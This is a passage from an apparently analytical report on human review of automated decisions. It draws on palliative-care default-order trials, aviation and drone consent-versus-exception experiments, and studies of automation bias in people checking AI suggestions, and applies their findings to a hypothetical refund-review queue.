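The closest parallel to opt-out review comes from palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Doctors often consult palliative specialists late or not at all. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordering the consultation automatically would change this.

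The trial ran in 11 US hospitals from 2016 to 2018 and covered patients aged 65 or over with advanced chronic lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Every hospital started with usual care, in which doctors had to order a consultation themselves, and switched to default orders at a randomly assigned time. The main analysis included 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days.

The trial made a palliative care consultation the default for patients who qualified. On the afternoon of a patient's second day, the hospital's software created a consultation order and sent the doctor in charge an alert with an explanation of why the patient qualified and how to cancel. Unless the doctor cancelled it, the order went to the palliative care team after 24 hours. Scott Halpern, the trial's senior author, told Alex Smith, co-host of the medical podcast GeriPal, that cancelling was no harder than ordering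 a consultation would normally be.

Doctors cancelled 9.6% of the default palliative care orders, according to Healio's *Default palliative care orders help more patients with COPD receive consultation* (2024). For just over half of these, they said the patient had no palliative care needs at the time. Specialists saw 43.9% of patients under the default, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and saw them more than a day earlier on average.

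In Raeke (2024), *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*, Courtright takes the low cancellation rate as a sign that doctors generally found the default acceptable. That may be right, but the rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because a doctor who considered the order and agreed leaves the same record as one who ignored the alert.

About 45% of patients had an order that nobody cancelled and still never saw a specialist. Some left or died before a specialist could reach them. For others, the team had no time or decided that someone else needed the visit more. The researchers neither required nor prohibited extra staff, and hospitals that added staff often did not keep them. Limited capacity also led the researchers to raise the minimum age for the default from a planned 45 to 65, after the palliative teams saw in a pilot year how many patients the lower age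 would include.

The specialists seem to have done real work in the consultations rather than merely signing a form. Under the default, patients had 40% higher odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order and 30% higher odds of going on to hospice care. Changes like these normally follow a conversation with the patient or family. Deaths in hospital did not differ reliably.

The default did not change the main outcome, length of stay. The median was 0.5% shorter, with a margin of error from 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer. Courtright and colleagues also estimated that the median stay was 9.6% shorter for patients who saw a specialist only because of the default. These patients made up 27.3% of the total, the difference between the 43.9% who saw a specialist with the default and the 16.6% who did without it. CHIBE's *Chart of the day* gives stays of about five days in both groups, so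 a 9.6% reduction would be roughly half a day.

Halpern considers this good evidence that the consultations themselves shorten stays. The method avoids the common mistake of comparing patients who saw a specialist with patients who did not, since the two groups differ in many other ways. But it assumes that the default affected stays only through the consultation. If the alert also prompted some doctors to rethink a patient's treatment, the estimate would be wrong. The estimate is also large compared with the overall result. A 9.6% reduction for 27.3% of patients would come to about 2.6% across all patients, compared with the 0.5% observed. Both results could still be true, because medians do not combine this neatly and the margin of error includes 2.6%. But the shorter stays are less certain than the extra consultations.

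A second trial tracked the steps from default to completed visit more closely. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) randomised 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients whom an algorithm had flagged as likely to need palliative care. In seven clinics, cancer doctors received a message that a referral would go ahead unless they replied within 48 hours, and that asked for a reason if they opted out. A nurse then telephoned the patient and offered a visit.

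Doctors in these clinics let the referral stand for 265 of the 296 patients. Of those 265, 166 agreed to a visit. In all, 130 of the 296 patients (43.9%) completed one, compared with 8.3% in the clinics without the default. The 43.9% matches the share in the hospital trial by coincidence. Most patients who came because of the default seem to have returned. Among those who completed a visit, 84% in the default clinics went back at least once, compared with 89% in the others.

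| | Hospital trial | Cancer clinic trial |
|---|---|---|
| Default referrals that doctors let stand | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| Patients who saw a specialist, with the default | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Patients who saw a specialist, without it | 16.6% | 8.3% |
| Length of stay | no difference | not an outcome |
| Patients' quality of life | not an outcome | no difference |
| Other changes under the default | more hospice care and do-not-resuscitate orders | less cancer drug treatment in the last two weeks of life |

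The default may not fully explain the cancer clinics' result. Doctors also had to give a reason for refusing, which made disagreeing take more effort, and a nurse approached the patients directly. Either of these could also have raised the number of visits. The outcomes are uncertain too. Fewer than 80 patients completed a follow-up survey at 24 weeks, too few to rule out a modest change in quality of life. The drop in late cancer treatment, from 16.1% to 6.5% of the patients who died, is based on 20 people in total.

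Parikh and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the patients whose doctors opted out and the rest. With only 31 refusals, a real difference would have been easy to miss. But if doctors were refusing on medical grounds, one might have expected the patients they opted out to look healthier, so the result is a reason to be more cautious about assuming that people opt out selectively.

*Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a broader review, also found large but unpredictable effects. It covers 51 studies of nudges, not only defaults, that encouraged clinicians to talk with patients about what they wanted from treatment. These conversations take effort, so they are a better guide to checking AI outputs than enrolment in a plan is. On average, the nudges multiplied the odds of a conversation by about four. In a new setting, however, a nudge could plausibly do anything from cutting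 the odds by nearly two thirds to multiplying them by 47. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

The next palliative care trials will test alternatives to calling in a specialist by default. According to Raeke, the Penn researchers plan to train and prompt patients' own hospital teams to provide the care themselves. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023) will ask clinicians at a planned six hospitals to choose between providing the care and calling in a specialist.

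### From single choices to a review queue

The palliative care trials give good reason to expect that opt-out review would raise the review rate, even among busy professionals who are free to refuse. They also show that a default can lead to skilled work, not just a log entry. It is much less clear whether opt-out review would raise the catch rate for AI errors.

In both trials, the default applied to the patient's usual doctor, who could let the referral stand by doing nothing. A specialist then did the work of meeting the patient, and had no preselected answer to approve. A refund clerk, by contrast, has to do the checking personally and starts from the AI's preselected decision. Clerks therefore resemble the doctor facing a preselected prescription at least as much as they resemble the palliative specialist.

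The specialists also had more reason than the shop's clerks to expect their effort to be useful. The default in the trials applied to seriously ill patients, many of whom a specialist could help, while most of the clerks' checks would find nothing wrong.

Repetition is probably the biggest difference between these trials and checking AI outputs. In most default trials, each participant makes one choice, such as whether to join a pension plan, so the default needs to work only once. A reviewer has to make the effort again for every item, perhaps hundreds of times a day. *Emotion Beyond Bias* predicts that changing how options are presented will work well for one-off choices and poorly for repeated effort, unless the change removes the need for that effort. The prediction is untested, because existing meta-analyses do not sort studies this way. Results from different fields are consistent with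 it, although the differences between fields are not statistically reliable. Nudges have had little average effect on health, where people often have to repeat the behaviour, and larger effects on food and environmental choices, which people often make once.

In the hospital trial, the same doctors and specialists dealt with default orders repeatedly for months. But the specialists could maintain the quality of each consultation by seeing fewer patients, and nobody punished them for leaving an order unfilled. If the shop's clerks had to close all 10,000 claims, they could keep up only by spending less time on each.

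Suppose the shop's clerks instead worked as the specialists did, checking 44% of the claims properly and leaving the rest. If they picked claims at random, they would miss 56 of the 100 wrong decisions. Clerks who could recognise risky claims would do better, though Courtright told Smith that the researchers do not know systematically how the palliative teams chose their patients. Patients whom the specialists did not reach continued with ordinary care, whereas the shop's verdict default would determine whether unchecked refunds went out anyway or customers waited for a clerk who might never get to them.

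## Simulator experiments with pilots and controllers

Decades before current AI systems, aviation researchers compared two ways of putting people in charge of automation. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes the action. The person who receives the proposal also has to check it, so these experiments resemble the shop's refund queue more closely than the trials in which a default order brought in a specialist do.

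*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that includes both arrangements. At level five, the machine acts only if its supervisor approves. At level six, the supervisor has a limited time to veto before the machine acts. At level eight, the machine acts and reports what it did only if the supervisor asks. The supervisor sees every proposal at levels five and six, so those levels differ only in the verdict default. Level eight corresponds to opt-in review. Researchers have used "management by exception" for arrangements like level six and like level eight, so an experiment on management by exception may concern the verdict default, the review default or both.

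Management by consent doesn't fit the report's terms perfectly either. Doing nothing blocks the action, but accepting is usually still the easiest way to clear the item. Requiring consent therefore keeps actions from going through while a clerk is away from the desk, but does much less to stop a clerk from accepting items without checking them. Pilots are also under more pressure to answer than clerks, because the aircraft keeps moving while the proposal is pending.

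### What pilots prefer and what they catch

In 1998, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter published a survey of 206 airline pilots. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them, and many found it too hard to override, too easy to override, or both.

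The survey shows what pilots wanted, but not whether consent helped them catch errors. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested that in a flight simulator. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Every descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or correct what the automation proposed.

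The conflicts were of two types, which *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself was wrong, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance was acceptable, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, more than expected, or something different when carrying it out. The experiment also varied time pressure and whether the display used text or graphics.

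Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes automation that does more than the pilot asked. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach. That makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway, where controllers still expect the pilot to respect the limits. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check only whether the system did what they asked. A refund clerk could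 make the same mistake by checking the amount of a refund but not noticing that the software had also closed the customer's account.

In another simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Trust also played a part. In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson reports that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The first result fits the idea of endorsement, since the clearance came from an authority the pilots trusted. The second is odd, because pilots who distrusted the automation should have had more reason to check. It suggests that automation bias cannot explain all the misses.

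How clearances were entered also mattered. Olson describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which one version of the cockpit loaded each clearance into the flight computer automatically. Pilots using that version were less likely to notice when a clearance to "descend" gave an altitude above the aircraft. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to fix the autopilot because they thought it was faulty. Typing the number might have made them think about it, and a shop could likewise have clerks type the refund amount instead of filling it in for them. But Olson also cites studies in which automation helped pilots notice failures, because it reduced their workload without hiding what the system was doing. The extra typing could therefore take attention that a busy clerk needs to assess the claim.

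Olson and Sarter's experiment is good evidence that trained people can approve a harmful action even when nothing happens without their approval. But all the pilots worked under management by consent, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have caught more or fewer conflicts if the automation had acted unless they vetoed it.

Vetoing can also take a lot of work, since a pilot who rejects a proposed route may have to build another one. In a study of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation came from the difficulty of reprogramming it, and the rest from the difficulty of taking manual control.

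### Why controllers struggle to intervene

Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to early management writers such as Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that managers should receive only condensed reports, in which an assistant had already pointed out anything unusual. In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted to apply the idea to air traffic control. Pilots would choose their own routes, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

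To find out what this would demand of controllers, Dekker and Woods gave four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher the rules of the proposed system and asked them to solve a series of invented incidents together. In one, an aircraft lost its radio, and probably its altitude reporting, just after its crew announced a climb. It was approaching a stream of rush-hour traffic, and nobody knew whether it would fly on to its home base or land somewhere nearer.

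One controller proposed taking command of all the incoming aircraft at once. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would space the aircraft further apart than necessary. They then considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre, but this would have flooded the controllers with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft seemed risky because nobody could predict what those behind would do. Even a general warning seemed of little use because the controllers did not know where the silent aircraft was going. In the end, one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?", and the group effectively left the problem to the pilots.

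Dekker and Woods conclude that management by exception puts the controller in a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify doing so, and must restrict many aircraft because it isn't yet clear which are in danger. A controller who waits for better evidence may have too little time left to act. An automatic alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody still has to set its threshold, and the alarm will tend to go off too early or too late.

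Controllers may not learn from experience when to step in, either. If a controller intervenes early to avoid a collision that would not have happened anyway, nobody finds out that the intervention was unnecessary. After a close call, controllers may intervene earlier for a while, then gradually return to waiting as the memory fades.

The study had six participants, who worked from static radar pictures without a real-time clock, and no group working by consent. It shows what experienced people found difficult, but not how often they would have failed. The dilemma is also milder in a refund queue, where a clerk can reverse a single wrong denial days later, but it is harder when the AI repeats the same mistake. A clerk who has seen three suspicious payouts has weak grounds for halting all refunds, but if the clerk waits for thirty, the shop may never recover the money.

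### Consent and exception compared in drone control

Drone researchers have directly compared management by consent with management by exception. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) studied how many simulated remote vehicles one person could control, and found that consent had clear performance advantages over both exception and manual control. *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management* (Reynolds, 2009) reports that operators working by consent completed missions more efficiently and understood the situation better than those working by exception. A similar study in 2004 also found poorer performance and higher workload under exception. But an efficient mission can still contain uncorrected errors, so these results are only indirect evidence of how often operators catch errors.

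Reynolds measured errors more directly. His 24 participants were university students. Eight were training as pilots, eight were training as air traffic controllers and eight were studying human factors. Each flew two simulated drone missions. On each mission, the drone took 15 pictures of vehicles on the ground, and software marked the vehicles it judged to be threats. The software was set to be right 80% of the time. Under consent, each picture stayed unprocessed until the participant accepted or rejected it. Under exception, the software processed the picture after 15 seconds unless the participant acted first or pressed a hold button.

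Accuracy was almost identical, at 95.5% under consent and 95.6% under exception. Because the software alone would have scored about 80%, these figures also give a minimum catch rate. Out of 100 pictures, the software would get about 20 wrong, and people who finished with 95.5 right must have corrected at least 15.5 of those, or 77%. The true catch rate was higher if they also spoiled some correct answers. Reynolds compares his results with those of Wasson (2005), who had used the same missions:

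| | Correct under consent | Correct under exception | Minimum catch rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds | 95.5% | 95.6% | 77% and 78% |
| Wasson | 89% | 88% | 45% and 40% |

Neither study suggests that the arrangement made much difference. Reynolds's participants also worked faster than Wasson's. Reynolds thinks this may be because his best performer won $100 and Wasson's won $20. That would fit the theory that people check more when they gain more from checking, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

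Reynolds's result is less informative about verdict defaults than it looks. His participants took under four seconds on average to process a picture, and none of them let the timer decide more than once. The software therefore made at most 24 of the 360 decisions under exception, and for most participants the two missions were practically the same task. Some called the timer a nuisance. Reynolds's data are consistent with a difference in overall accuracy of up to about two percentage points either way. Because only a fifth of the pictures contained an error, the catch rates could still have differed by about ten points. *Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences and Automation Management Strategies* (Liu, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the study, also reported no significant differences.

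A default verdict that applies when people do nothing can matter only if they sometimes fail to act. With 15 pictures to check and plenty of time for each, participants almost always acted. If the shop automatically released refund decisions after 48 hours and its clerks were three days behind, most decisions would be released before a clerk had checked them.

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) gave twelve operators a much busier task, supervising four simulated armed drones each in two half-hour sessions. For three of the operators, software armed and fired the weapons automatically after giving them up to 30 seconds to veto. The other nine had to give these commands themselves, with varying amounts of help in planning. During the sessions, operators received messages, with an audible alert, that certain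 targets were no longer to be attacked.

The exception group did best on several measures, including how long the drones waited for attention. But across the whole experiment, operators destroyed eight targets they should have spared. Each operator nominally had five chances to make this mistake, two in the quieter session and three in the busier one. Operators made it in one of 24 chances (4%) in the quieter session and seven of 36 (19%) in the busier one.

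In the study's summary, the wrong strikes are associated with management by exception. The detailed results are less clear, because the group with the least automation also made more of these mistakes than the two groups in between, and the differences between groups were not statistically reliable. With three people in each group, one careless operator could have produced the pattern. The study also had no group that worked strictly by consent, because operators in the other groups started each attack themselves instead of approving one the software proposed. The effect of workload is better supported, because every operator took part in both sessions and the difference between the two sessions was statistically significant.

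### From half an hour in a simulator to a day in the office

Airline pilots have far more training than most office reviewers, so the errors they miss are a reason to doubt that training alone would make clerks reliable. But pilots have to understand a complicated machine while it is moving, whereas a clerk can put a difficult claim aside and reread the customer's letter. The harmful effect of time pressure should therefore carry over to offices where managers set tight quotas, but less to those where reviewers control their own pace.

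Errors were also much more common in the simulators. Every one of Olson and Sarter's descents contained a conflict, and the software in Reynolds's study was wrong about one picture in five, compared with one refund decision in a hundred. Since people tend to miss rare errors more often, Reynolds's minimum catch rate of 77% is probably too optimistic for the refund queue. His participants looked at only 30 pictures, yet some found the work boring and said the prize or the competition kept them attentive. Clerks who check claims all day, every week, have much more time to lose interest.

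The experiments with pilots and drones also showed every proposal to a person. They can therefore help predict how often people catch errors in outputs they are given to review, including approval prompts from a coding agent. They cannot show whether people would catch more errors by checking everything or by checking only what somebody asked about.

The pilots' trouble with unexpected actions may be the result most likely to recur in offices, because it depends less on speed or flying skill. A reviewer who sees only "approve refund?" isn't prompted to check whether approval would also close the account or cancel an order. Listing everything that approval would change might help, unless the list is as cluttered as the page on which a quarter of the pilots missed the error.

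## Experiments on people checking AI suggestions

Pilots in the simulators judged what an aircraft was about to do, while office reviewers more often judge an answer the software has already filled in, such as a refund amount or a draft reply.

Survey researchers studied this kind of checking long before AI systems made the suggestions. When someone writes "I fix lorries" on a census form, a coder turns the answer into a standard job code, and a second coder may check it. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first code and decides whether it is right. In independent verification, the checker codes the answer without seeing the first code, and someone then compares the two. Independent verification takes longer, but the checker cannot simply agree with the first code.

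Almost every AI review queue uses dependent verification. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) draw on survey research to explain why it fails. In that account, checkers try to save mental effort and rely on rules of thumb. They are swayed by how competent or likeable the source seems, and they assume that a suggestion has some logic behind it. Beck and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between checkers as proof of quality, because two clerks who have seen the AI's answer may agree only because it influenced them both.

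### When rejecting an answer takes extra work

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States check ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and the workers judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

The researchers randomised three things. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the other half only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. They then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

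Having to enter the correct value makes rejecting a figure more work. Participants who had to do this missed more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but accuracy did not differ in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

So the burden of disagreeing led people to catch a smaller share of errors, but it didn't make them less accurate overall. Whether that matters to the refund shop depends on which mistakes are worse. If a wrongly rejected decision only takes up a few minutes of a colleague's time, the shop should care mostly about the missed errors.

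The drop in wrongful rejections may not reflect better judgement, either. One of the correct figures looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two accepted ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 79% of participants rejected it. Anything that makes people more reluctant to reject figures will improve their score on a table like that, even if they understand the figures no better.

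Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the work, so that one group judges whether answers are right and another corrects the ones the first group flags. A refund clerk could then click "wrong" as quickly as "right" and leave a colleague to work out the correct amount.

The bonus had no clear effect. It was small and most people could not expect to win it, but participants may also have been trying hard already. They caught 82% of misspelt or mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the accounting rules, they caught only 31%. Paying people to try harder would not help much with errors they don't know how to recognise.

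Seeing three wrong figures at the start had no clear effect either, though it should have made participants more suspicious if reviewers quickly learn from experience how far to trust an AI. Participants' existing attitudes to AI predicted performance better. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who viewed it more favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. These are correlations, so they do not show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work.

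The experiment had no group that read the tables without a suggested figure, so it can't show how many of the missed errors came from seeing the AI's answer and how many were mistakes people would have made anyway.

### Which answers people should check

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether people should check every answer. In the first stage of their online experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of how likely each statement was to be true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate participants had a better chance of winning $20.

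People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave even odds. The checking model described earlier predicts this sensible use of limited time. But participants would have scored higher by accepting the AI's answer whenever it put the chance of truth below 33% or above 69%. Between those limits, they did better than the AI. At even odds, where the AI could do no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time.

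Automation bias cannot explain this pattern, because these people overruled the AI too often. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the main cause was participants' overconfidence in what they had found themselves. Removing that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's estimate its proper weight would have added only 0.1. The drop in effort did little to reduce accuracy.

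In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants worked under several arrangements, including these four:

| Who decides | People see the AI's estimate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every statement | no | 68.9% |
| People decide every statement | yes | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | no | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | yes | 74.9% |

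The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so people improved the results when they saw only the uncertain statements and made them slightly worse when they judged every statement. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements made no reliable difference.

This comes closer to comparing review defaults than the other experiments in this section, because the arrangements changed which outputs reached a person. People did not judge the uncertain statements detectably better once the easy ones were removed. The researchers had predicted the accuracy of the mixed arrangement from how people handled uncertain statements when they saw everything, and the prediction was off by only 0.1 percentage points. The gain came from not having people review answers they would have made worse. But participants judged only eight statements under each arrangement, which is too few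 to show whether a shorter queue helps a tired reviewer.

The same thing could happen in the refund shop. If its clerks caught half of the 100 wrong decisions but also overturned 3% of the 9,900 correct ones, they would fix 50 errors and create 297. At this 1% error rate, clerks who catch half the errors fix more than they create only if they overturn fewer than about 0.5% of correct decisions. The shop could avoid much of the damage by having a second clerk confirm each reversal.

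Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about works only if its confidence matches its accuracy. The shop would need to keep checking a random sample of confident decisions to find out if this stopped being true, because otherwise no person would see the AI's confident mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues counted every mistake equally in their main analysis, but the shop might want a person to look at a $5,000 refund even when the AI is sure.

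The case for routine review gets weaker as the AI improves. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and projected the results from how people had behaved in 2024. With web search, the new model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw its estimates and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best arrangement sends 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the model alone. Even this gain may be overstated, because 12 of the 20 supposed model errors that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

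### Doctors given wrong suggestions

Unlike the fact-checkers, who trusted themselves too much, doctors in several experiments deferred to the AI too easily. In one study cited in the EDPS briefing, 27 radiologists gave each mammogram a standard score for how suspicious it looked, after seeing a score that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested scores were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

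*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by radiologists' experience. When the suggestion was right, all three groups scored about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the most experienced. These figures may understate how many radiologists noticed a problem, because some may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong score.

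Earlier research on mammograms found a similar problem with less sophisticated software. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites work from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

Training in AI does not seem to eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians, half of whom received some flawed recommendations from a language model. That half averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of this gap may come from the first group missing out on correct advice rather than being misled by flawed advice.

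Reviewers of drafted text have to notice what is missing as well as what is wrong. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is a much better result than the radiologists achieved with wrong scores, likely in part because a doctor who has just spoken to the patient knows what the note should contain. But serious errors remained after editing even in simulations, and omissions may be especially hard to spot because a note that leaves out an allergy, for example, can look correct.

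A drafted reply to a patient could leave out a warning in the same way. The doctor may also be answering a question about an appointment from months ago, and so have less to compare the draft against. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, and many of the results it reports concern how clear or empathetic the drafts were and how much clinicians changed them. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. But a doctor can rewrite a draft's greeting without noticing that a warning is missing.

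### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's answer sways reviewers, an obvious remedy is to have them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, then let them revise it.

Cognitive forcing techniques make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these techniques reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations of its recommendations did. They also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most, so the techniques might help an organisation's keenest reviewers more than its least engaged ones.

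More recent evidence also suggests that order matters. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both laypeople and clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that explanations sometimes seemed to do more harm than good. However, deferring less improves decisions only when the AI is wrong.

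*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which some people judged before seeing the answers of an AI that was failing badly. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Half of the 48 saw the AI's answer before listening. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

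The instructions said the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

In the first block, 81% of participants' final answers were correct, which was worse than the AI alone. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, and participants caught 58% of the errors. Those who had seen the AI's answer first caught 65%, compared with 52% for those who had made their own judgment first.

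Participants who judged first gave initial answers that were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so they had not become worse at recognising heart sounds. Their final answers became less accurate because they replaced correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led people to blame themselves when they and the AI disagreed. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

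The trial does not show that judging first is harmful. Each group had only 24 people, and the results for the last block are compatible with anything from a 27-point disadvantage to a two-point advantage for judging first. Over all four blocks, the groups performed about equally well. A real AI system might also fail more gradually, or only on certain patients. But the result seriously undermines the expectation that judging first protects against a malfunction, because people gave up correct answers they had already found.

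Agarwal and colleagues also found little to gain from collecting people's own assessments. They calculated that an ideal combination of each person's assessment and the AI's estimate would be right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the 74.9% achieved by dividing the statements between people and the AI. This is only indirect evidence about having people judge first, because the people had already seen the AI's estimate when they gave their assessments.

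Instead of asking a clerk to reconsider a first answer that differs from the AI's, the refund shop could send the claim to a second clerk who has seen neither answer. In the last block of the heart sound trial, every correct first answer would have triggered this second review. Because clerks would have to decide each claim from scratch, the shop might use the method only for a sample of claims or for large refunds.

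### Telling reviewers that an AI gave the answer

Besides making review the default, an organisation can try to make reviewers more careful by labelling AI answers as such. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how this label affected 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark without knowing the subject.

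When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed it came from an algorithm. Their own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 when it was labelled as an algorithm's. Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 points, or 22%, using a regression, although the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically reliable difference.

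The label therefore did not make teachers more vigilant on average in either case. Teachers deferred more only when the AI was strict, which is evidence against the idea that people defer to AI whatever it recommends. Teachers who rated the algorithm as more able and responsible were more likely to leave its harsh marks alone. If refund clerks behave similarly, they may accept an AI's wrongful denial more readily than its wrongful payment, at the customer's expense.

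The extra deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology. This fits the finding by Beck and colleagues that people who like AI miss more of its errors. An organisation's most enthusiastic AI users may therefore be the reviewers least likely to object.

### Rare errors and long sessions

Errors were common in these experiments, as in the simulators. Four of the last seven emissions figures were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 mammogram scores. People may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in the refund queue than they did in these experiments or the simulators.

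In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues measured how much more often people miss rare targets, using a search task that resembled baggage screening. Participants looking for tools among overlapping objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner, and they get used to answering "nothing here". Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could take back their last answer, which suggests that some were hasty key presses. Later experiments with harder images still found many misses. An "undo" button is easy to add to a review queue, but it will not help someone who never saw the error.

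People also miss more when they have to keep watch for a long time. During the Second World War, radar operators missed signals late in their watches, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to reproduce the effect. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. In medicine, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that vigilance alone is an unreliable safeguard against AI errors, and they propose designs that help clinicians stay vigilant.

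The newer experiments provide little direct evidence that effort declines over a session. Participants in the emissions study spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Waning effort could explain the difference, but so could practice or the fact that the same three tables always came first. The fact-checkers also got faster over sessions that typically lasted about 44 minutes, with almost no change in accuracy. The participants who judged heart sounds for themselves were as accurate at the end as at the beginning. However, these sessions were short and the participants knew that researchers were measuring their performance, so a clerk in the fifth hour of a shift may still become less attentive, as Mackworth's volunteers did.

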